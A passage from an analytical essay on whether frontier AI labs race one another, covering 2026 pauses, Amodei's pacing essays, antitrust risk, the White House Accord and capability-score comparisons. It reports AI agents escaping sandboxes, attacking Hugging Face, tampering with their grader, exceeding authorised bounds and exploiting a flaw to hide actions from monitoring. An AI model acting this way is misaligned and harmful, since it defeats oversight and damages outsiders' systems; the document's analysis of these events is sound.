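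thezvi also doubts some of the evidence from hiring. Candidates may praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much it matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to influence how others build it, and so encourages them to hurry as well as to be careful. He argues that a company can set a good example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic has less reason to make its willingness to pause depend on having a lead.

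## The attempt to slow down together in 2026

In the earlier example of Richardson's equations, two labs that react to each other at a = 0.5 each settle at 20. If one of them holds itself at 10, the other drifts down to 15 because it has less to keep up with. So if rivalry pushes labs to speed up, restraint by one should slow the others at least a little. We can compare this prediction with what happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work and their chief executives asked the whole industry to slow down. A lab counts as reacting here only if it slowed because another lab had, so two labs that stopped in the same month because both had accidents would not count.

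### From the July incident to Amodei's essay

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system that graded them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the legal questions that followed.

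Employees of AI companies also published an open letter that year, titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wanted government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They presumably wanted this because nobody had those tools yet.

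OpenAI responded to the incident by stopping some of its training. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that the two-week pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

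At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed accidents of its own, in which its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured security tests. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Neither company is known to have made its August pause depend on the other's. The obvious explanation for both pauses is that each company had agents attacking outsiders' computers. Anthropic may still have reacted to OpenAI by taking OpenAI's accident as a warning about its own tests. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

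On 12 September, after companies had paused separately, Amodei (2026) proposed a common pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on safety.

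Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but the rest of the plan required other companies or governments to act.

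Altman and Musk backed the essay the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon did too. Altman also promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The companies had done some preparation before this quick response. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), so Altman may well have known the essay was coming.

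### What stopped, and for how long

About a week after the essay, OpenAI paused for the second time in three months. The Press Trust of India reported that the company had stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and running them with tools. News reports differed on the cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had behaved unexpectedly towards government websites, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traced it to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet.

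On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. This decision held back a product, whereas OpenAI's pauses had affected models still in development.

The table sets these decisions beside what competitors did at the time. It includes the delay that Anthropic announced in November.

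| Decision | What stopped | How long | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for the latest models; largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | Anthropic paused some of its own work, then released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI restarted its largest run and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
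| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead | Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5; Google previewed Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | OpenAI and Google released flagship models |

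In none of these cases is a competitor known to have stopped because the first company did. This is weaker evidence against a downward reaction than it seems, since a company can't cancel a launch it has spent months preparing just because a rival stops for 11 days. Most of the models in the right-hand column were nearly finished when the pauses began. OpenAI released two cheaper models two days into its own September pause, which shows that a short stop in training has little effect on what customers see.

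During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, decided for itself that the repairs were good enough, and resumed training. This work answered Amodei's earlier question about what a company would do with the extra time.

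OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. If Anthropic had also paused and relied on public statements to know when to resume, it would have stayed paused for three weeks while its main competitor trained. No lab could safely match another's pause if it had only public statements to go by.

### Why evaluators were easier to match than a speed limit

The burden of letting evaluators in is about the same whatever a company's rivals do. The company has to show secrets to outsiders and give up staff time, but it doesn't fall behind if nobody follows its example. It may also benefit from acting alone, since recruits and customers like to see outside checks. Altman could match that promise without asking what Google or xAI would do.

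How much a lab loses by slowing down depends on whether its rivals slow down too. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. If both stop for six weeks, the lead is still three months. If only the leader stops, the lead shrinks to six weeks, and if only the follower stops, it grows to four and a half months. Each lab therefore improves its position relative to the other by continuing, whatever the other does.

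The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modeled a two-player race. In one of the model's four situations, which they call Trust, both players would prefer a joint pause but each fears being the only one to keep it. If Anthropic and OpenAI are in that situation, as their chief executives' statements imply, reliable checks that both were keeping the pause would be enough to let them slow down. If they care mainly about staying ahead, they would need penalties as well.

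Compliance with a limit on the pace of AI development is very hard to check from outside. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. The SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei conceded that companies could get round limits on the inputs to training.

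Evaluators can see more from inside a company. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, to review its internal data and interview its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. So an embedded evaluator can measure pace, at least roughly, and Amodei had good reason to call evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. But this estimate is too rough to enforce a limit with, and METR had to rely on what the company gave it.

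Evaluators would also need a measure that works the same way in every lab. In November OpenAI proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own models' improvement on this measure, although competitors could learn from it. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admitted that the values are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, the source of much recent progress. A lab held to a perplexity limit could therefore keep its score steady and improve its models through reasoning. InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

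The evaluators' access has also fallen short of the promise so far. The blogger Zvi writes that both labs have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. In *AI #195*, he calls OpenAI's arrangement "somewhat embedded evaluators". Even partial access has been useful. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

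### Why an agreement on pace may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits against the harm, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output, since rivals would promise one another to halt work on new models and keep them off the market. A court that saw it that way would not consider whether the pause improved safety.

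The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the problem is solved. He compares three versions:

- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little legal concern, because there is no agreement.
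- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's products.
- The labs sign a formal agreement with each other. A court could condemn this as a plain restriction of output.

Labs need commitments, notices, checks and consequences for cheating before they can trust each other to pause. Each of these leaves evidence that would prove an agreement in court, so the versions of the scheme with the least legal risk are also the least likely to hold.

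A safety defence may not help much in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that AI might be different, since most of the people at risk are not party to any transaction. A court might look more favourably on a pause that depends on monitored tests. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

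On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business that makes Grok) and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* they allege that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. According to Stan, the plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

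Amodei wrote that certain safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law, and Lehane's statement about joint work came the next day. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to proceed without one as proof of intent. This makes openness legally risky for the companies, because plaintiffs can use a chief executive's public questions about whether something is legal as evidence against him.

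The obvious weakness of the case is proving harm. To win damages, consumers have to show that the agreement left them with worse or later models than they would have had otherwise. Altman's firmest promise concerned evaluators and would not limit any company's output, and all four companies went on releasing models. Four days after the suit, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within hours of each other. Even the September pause would be hard to blame on the alleged pact, since OpenAI had a security failure that could explain it.

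Existing law gave the companies' request for an exemption little support. Holland & Knight describes the current protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as partial. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal competition law, had opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect work on AI safety. Felstead wants such guidance to say when a court should weigh a pause on its merits. The guidance would offer limited protection, because state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy and consumers can sue on their own. A law requiring developers to stop at a specified threshold would mostly remove the problem, since obeying a law is not conspiring. When the plaintiffs filed their suit, Congress had passed no exemption and no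 agency had ordered the companies to slow down.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is understandable, because competitors in any industry would like permission to discuss their plans with each other. Felstead is more sympathetic to the labs, but he also rejects a general exemption. He wants a narrow one, with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion.

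Competition law better explains why the companies didn't sign an agreement to slow down than why each of them kept going. Any lab could have slowed down by itself without legal risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so for a few weeks without needing a waiver.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

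None of those terms limits how fast a company may develop its models, which is unsurprising because Trump had already refused to slow the industry down. But Meta and Nvidia joined the Accord, while accounts of who backed Amodei's essay list only Altman, Musk and Hassabis. Companies that disagree about pace can easily make the same promises about oversight, for the same reason that Altman could match one so quickly. Amodei welcomed the Accord because it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

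An auditor who works under a voluntary agreement can do little if a company ignores the findings. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised this objection about Anthropic's evaluators two weeks earlier. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

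### Amodei's second essay

Amodei's September essay had already called regulation the most effective way to pace AI, because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the proposed law, regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they found the risks unacceptable. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei still thought stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

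Anthropic had also acted on its own, moving the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei promised a longer delay if safety work was not far enough along by then. More than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, were moving to safety and security projects. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had repaired more than 18,000 security flaws. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that it had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another. Smaller research projects continued.

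Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. OpenAI's latest proposal did not cause it either, because Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month. OpenAI's September pause came early enough to have influenced the decision, but Anthropic said its reason was a higher standard of safety.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial concession, since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. On METR's estimate, however, the concession is smaller than the recent gain in speed. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, and made no progress for six weeks of the year, its pace over the year would still be about 77 percent higher. The actual loss should be smaller, because only pre-training is delayed. Anthropic also had more customers than it could serve, so it could presumably earn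 money with some of the idle computing power.

The new speed limit on recursive self-improvement could matter more. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help build a more capable one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. If a lab finished a new frontier model every 91 days, a 14-day wait would let its researchers use the newest model for this work on 77 of those days. A 60-day wait would leave them 31 days, and a 90-day wait only one, so they would nearly always work with a model one generation old. The longer wait would most affect the labs that depend most on AI to do their research, and a lab that accepted it alone would give its rivals a large advantage.

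OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and for proof of sufficient safeguards before a company crosses each threshold. They cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards, under which careful developers would not fall behind. They did not commit OpenAI to a delay or a waiting period like Anthropic's, and they did not say who would enforce the limits. As in September, OpenAI answered Anthropic within hours with a proposal for all companies and did not slow its own training in return.

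### A cartel, a sales pitch, or too little

Critics of the slowdown disagree about what is wrong with it. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would protect large companies from new ones that can't afford to comply, and that the open models which may one day threaten Anthropic and OpenAI would suffer most. The argument has some force, because a shared limit on pace keeps the ranking roughly as it is and so benefits the companies at the top most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. But cartels usually exist to keep prices up, and Anthropic and OpenAI both cut the prices of their flagship models by a fifth in November, so even if they were colluding on pace, they were still competing hard for customers.

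Others see a sales pitch. Karpf observes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the work begin, and that Anthropic alone will judge when its safeguards are ready. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. It described the delay in its prospectus as a risk to investors, then presented it after the listing as leadership on safety.

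The prospectus supports Anthropic on the main point, though, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the second essay, which suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss. But a major stock index was adding the company that day, so index funds had to buy the shares. Amodei has also pointed to an earlier, longer delay, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and, he said, probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic accepted a competitive loss for the sake of caution at least once before it had a stock listing to promote.

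thezvi thinks Anthropic is doing too little. He supports embedded evaluators and mandatory risk reports, but he doubts that the law could stop a company from writing a report that satisfies the rules and hides what matters. Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law alongside the policy it uses itself. He also thinks Amodei has avoided the main question, which is whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company stopped together. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and that objection would not apply in this case. thezvi wants him to answer the question and suspects that he would not favour such a pause.

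## Reaction or each company's own plans: the cases compared

The decisions in the seven cases range from choosing the hour of a launch to renting computers for ten years. The table shows how each case fares on the four tests: whether the company knew of the rival's move, whether it changed an existing plan, what reasons are on record, and whether a common cause could explain the decision.

| Case | Knew of the rival's move? | Changed an existing plan? | Reasons on record | Possible common cause |
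|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google after ChatGPT, 2022–2023 | Yes | Staffing, release standards and a search chatbot, but not most of the 20 products | Leaked slides; Google disputed the scale | Similar technology at many companies; proof of public demand |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Yes | OpenAI's hidden reasoning, but not o3-mini's date or data-centre budgets | Public comments by OpenAI's managers | Published methods |
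| OpenAI after Gemini 3, 2025 | Yes | Several projects postponed; GPT-5.2 probably earlier by up to 20 days | Leaked memo, confirmed by executives | Proof that pre-training still worked |
| Same-day launches and price cuts, 2026 | Partly, through leaks | One launch 15 minutes earlier; probably OpenAI's November price cut | Almost none | Favoured weekdays, a busy autumn, falling costs |
| Capital, computing power and staff | Yes | OpenAI's pay; unclear for data centres | Memo on pay; remarks on the risk of building too little | Customer demand, easy money |
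| Safety rules, 2023–2026 | Anthropic acted on what it expected | Anthropic's pledge to pause; OpenAI's exception apparently unused | Written into the policies | No reliable tests for dangerous thresholds |
| Slowing down, 2026 | Yes | Outside evaluators, but no known pause | Security failures, higher safety standards | Accidents with AI agents |

The companies nearly always knew what their rivals were doing, so this knowledge distinguishes few of the cases. The cases differ much more in how far a company departed from its plans and for how long.

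### Which decisions moved

In several cases, companies launched earlier than planned, but never by much. ChatGPT came out early by at most three or four months, GPT-5.2 by at most 20 days, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 minutes. The largest shift was also the earliest, and labs now release models so often that they have little room to move a launch forward.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the benchmarking company Arena, said in the Reuters article carried by The Indian Express that whenever Anthropic releases something, the bet is that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. OpenAI released models about once a month in 2026, so one of its releases would usually have come within a month of Anthropic's, whether or not OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic.

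Rivals had more influence on what the labs worked on, but these changes seem to last only where the lab already had its own reasons to make them. OpenAI's December order to postpone advertising went against its own plans, because it needed the money, and the postponement lasted less than seven weeks. Its turn to coding, where its product was already growing quickly, has lasted. Google's merger of its two research groups has also lasted, and Google had reasons for it apart from ChatGPT.

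Whether a company's spending reacts to rivals depends on how quickly the company can change it. OpenAI adjusted researchers' pay within weeks of Meta's offers. Data-centre budgets rose at all the big companies at the same time, but the evidence doesn't link any increase to a particular rival's announcement.

Companies mostly loosened their safety rules. Google raised the risk it would accept in 2023, OpenAI wrote its exception in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge in 2026, each gaining more freedom to release models or continue training. By contrast, OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 led no rival to pause, as far as outsiders know.

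This difference could matter a great deal if it lasts. In the earlier example of Richardson's equations, two labs with a = 0.5 settle at 20 each. Suppose lab B spends 30 for a few years and lab A rises to 25 in response. When B stops its extra spending, Richardson's equations bring both back to 20. But if A reacts only to increases, it stays at 25 and B settles at 22.5, so a temporary burst has raised spending permanently. But the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, so it's too early to say that labs react only to increases.

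### The case for internal drives

The internal-drive explanation can hold even if executives pay attention to their rivals, as long as they would have moved at much the same pace without them.

Many frontier AI companies believed in scaling, the idea that larger training runs produce better models, before they were competing for customers, as Ilya Sutskever's 2017 emails show. The big spenders also kept to their data-centre plans after DeepSeek released R1, even though any company buying chips reluctantly then had an excuse to buy fewer. Their continued spending is weaker evidence of independent planning than it looks, because each may have kept buying for fear that the others would.

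Long schedules also limit what a reaction can change. OpenAI had begun preparing GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 came out, and Anthropic orders computing power at least a year ahead. The supply of chips has also grown steadily. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A lab alarmed by a rival can't do much to change that year's output of chips, so the growth in supply could keep progress steady however the labs react to each other.

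Customer demand gives labs another reason to expand, and customers switch suppliers more slowly than labs overtake one another. Taboga cites a study covering May to September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80 percent of the text on OpenRouter. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90 percent of their performance. If customers stay despite such a price gap, a rival's launch threatens a lab's revenue less than one would expect from the rankings. By July 2026, however, the closed models of the leading American labs had lost much of their share of OpenRouter traffic.

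The newest internal drive is the use of AI to build AI. A lab with a tool that speeds up its research will use it whether or not rivals are close behind. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

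But the same tool makes being behind a greater disadvantage. If AI assistance doubles a lab's progress from 14 to 28 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and a rival gets the same assistance three months later, the first lab gains 3.5 points on the rival in that time. That is more than the margin of most recent changes in the lead. Labs that expect this have a stronger reason to react to each other than they had in 2022.

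These internal drives explain why a lab would keep building, but not how fast it would go with nobody close behind. OpenAI's long lead after GPT-4 is the closest thing to an experiment on that question. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126.2, and GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, scored 126.0. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead on 29 February 2024 with 126.5. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo that scored 127.6 40 days later, and GPT-4o, which scored 128.8, five weeks after that. If internal drives alone had set OpenAI's pace, we would not expect its scores to stay flat while it led and rise soon after a rival passed it.

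There are other explanations for that year. The differences are smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, which runs from about 121 to 130. OpenAI can't have trained a new large model in 40 days. Its board fired and reinstated Altman in November 2023, which probably disrupted its work. The company was presumably also working on its first reasoning models, which raised the best score to 136.6 in September 2024. The episode is only slight evidence against the view that each company follows its own plans alone.

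### Whether alarms speed up the frontier

If alarms sped up the whole frontier, the best available score should rise faster after one. OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3 is the easiest to check, because strong models came out shortly before and after it. GPT-5 had the best score on 7 August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro passed it 103 days later, and GPT-5.3-Codex took the record 79 days after that.

Whether progress sped up after Gemini 3 depends on which edition of the scores one uses, because Epoch AI recalculates them. In a July 2026 edition, the best score rose 3.4 points in the 103 days before Gemini 3 and 2.4 points in the 79 days after, a slight slowdown from about 12 points a year to 11. In the September edition, the gains are 3.1 and 3.2 points, an apparent speed-up from about 11 points a year to 15, although the models had not changed between editions. Gemini 3 Pro's own score was 153.1, 153.4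 and 154.0 in three editions, and the September edition gives a plausible range of 151 to 155.

Comparing longer periods is no more conclusive. On the September scores, the record rose 10.4 points in the nine months before Altman's memo of 1 December 2025 and 9.4 points in the nine months after it. But 8.7 of those 9.4 points came by 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, so measuring only to that date gives a rate of 22 points a year.

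Frontier progress looks very steady over the whole period. Epoch AI fits a straight line rising 14 points a year to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and none lies more than 2.2 points from it. That period includes the panic over R1, the code red over Gemini 3 and OpenAI's turn to coding.

The slope did change once. Models without step-by-step reasoning had improved by only about 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. Three measures showed a speed-up, and separate lines for models with and without step-by-step reasoning fitted them best. The fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Several labs adopted the same published technique, and this shared cause fits the change better than alarm at a rival's release does.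 The date of the change is uncertain, though, because an older Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, before the first reasoning models and only weeks after Claude 3 Opus had ended OpenAI's lead.

An alarm like the code red could speed up progress without visibly changing the trend line. If it had made the frontier improve 25 percent faster, the gain over 79 days would be about 0.8 points, less than the usual scatter of the records around the line. If OpenAI orders computing power as far ahead as Anthropic does, chips it ordered because of Gemini 3 would arrive between late 2026 and the middle of 2027, too late to affect these records. Gemini 3 is also a single event, and Google, Anthropic and others released models in the same months for their own reasons.

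The largest problem is that the labs were rivals throughout. Epoch AI argues that small leads keep companies under constant pressure to develop better models. If rivalry accounted for half of the pace every month, the line would be just as straight as if it accounted for none. We could only tell the difference by looking at a period in which the labs did not compete, and the index covers no such period.

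The record has since risen faster. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, more than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The September line, extended to the day of its release, gives about 168, with a 90 percent range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record. Fable 5.2 came after an autumn of pauses, and no alarm is known to have prompted it, so AI's growing part in research would be the more natural explanation. However, this is only one model, and its score may not be comparable with the older ones. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index.

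### What studies of other industries found

Economists have tested for racing in industries with better records. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) examined drug research, where the first company to patent a medicine can take most of the profit. Theory suggested that such a prize would trap companies in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each spends more because the others do and all spend too much. Ten major pharmaceutical firms provided internal data on individual research programmes, so the economists could compare, for example, what different firms spent on the same kind of medicine.

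Cockburn and Henderson found that the firms' investment was only weakly correlated once they had accounted for events that affected everyone. They also found that a firm's research went better when its rivals had good results, which they took as evidence that firms learn from each other's work. If rivals were using up a limited stock of discoveries, one firm's success should have made the others' research less productive.

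Learning from a rival can look like racing against it. Suppose a lab is considering a $100 million project that will be worth $200 million if it works. If the lab puts the chance of success at 30 percent, the project is worth $60 million on average, and the lab should turn it down. If a competitor then shows that the method works, the lab raises its estimate to 90 percent, the project's average value rises to $180 million, and the lab goes ahead. Anthropic's turn to reasoning models and much of the copying that followed R1 could be cases of such learning.

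Cockburn and Henderson didn't claim to have ruled out strategic behaviour, and they noted that theories of it are compatible with many patterns of spending, including those in which rivals' spending is only weakly related. For drug firms, a medicine is one prize among many, but some AI lab leaders believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain an advantage over everyone else. Those leaders may race harder than the drug firms did, even though an ordinary lead in AI lasts only weeks.

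In the disk drive industry, by contrast, *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner 1997) found that a firm's position relative to its competitors helped to explain when it innovated, and that firms behind the leader innovated more. The result generally held with controls for technological opportunity, shortage of finance, and the entry and exit of firms. It agrees with Jennifer Reinganum's theory that a leader gains less from a new product because it replaces the leader's own sales. For example, if a new drive would earn $100 million, a leader already earning $60 million from its old drive gains only $40 million, while a follower earning $20 million gains $80 million.

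The alarms at Google, Meta and OpenAI fit this pattern well, because each came when a rival had passed the company or seemed about to. Google's caution with LaMDA also resembles that of the leader in Reinganum's model, because a chatbot would have replaced some of Google's own advertising.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough version of Lerner's test for eight labs. The table shows each lab's best score by 1 September 2025 and by 1 September 2026, both taken from the September 2026 edition.

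| Company | 2025 | 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 12 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9 |
| Google | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 155.2 | 13 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 | 17 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22 |

The labs that started lower mostly gained more. Meta, the furthest behind, gained the most, in the year after it spent heavily on new researchers. But followers would catch up even without reacting to anyone, because copying a known method is easier than finding a new one. The sample also leaves out labs that fell behind and gave up. We therefore can't tell from these eight labs whether the followers worked harder or only had an easier task, which is why Lerner's controls matter.

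Lerner also found weaker effects where there were many entrants or where firms made drives for their own use. By that reasoning, Google and Meta, which build many of their models for their own products, should react less than labs that sell models to others. Meta's war rooms and its offers to researchers don't fit this.

### Data that would allow the same tests

To repeat Cockburn and Henderson's study with AI labs, researchers would need monthly records of the computing power and staff each lab gave to each project. They could then remove the effects of shared events, such as new chips or a published method, and see whether the remaining changes followed rivals' launches. Five labs with ten projects each would yield 800 observations over four years of quarterly figures, far more than the seven cases here. The drug firms in their study shared comparable records, so commercial secrecy need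 not prevent such a study.

Public sources could supply part of this. Anthropic's prospectus separated computing for customers from computing for research, and regular reports of that split would show whether research computing grew after a rival's release. OpenAI's perplexity figures, though limited, could also help, and thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI called on others to publish theirs. If labs dated each figure by when training ended, researchers could follow each lab's progress without the distortion of launch dates.

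The scores and release dates needed for Lerner's test already exist. Researchers still lack data on each lab's computing power, its available money, and the date it finished each model. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could collect this data, along with dated copies of release plans, and publish it all after a year or two, when it would no longer help a competitor.

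## Could rivalry between companies sustain the race without rivalry between states?

The United States and China were competing over AI during most of the cases above, so those cases can't show how companies would behave if no states were competing. Formal models can help, because the modeler chooses the players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) has the United States and China as its two main players. Other researchers have left governments out and asked whether companies would race on their own.

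### Racing by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It was written two years before OpenAI existed and published in a journal in 2016. In the model, chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

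The choice also depends on enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to another. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't care who succeeds, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering it when the two effects balance:

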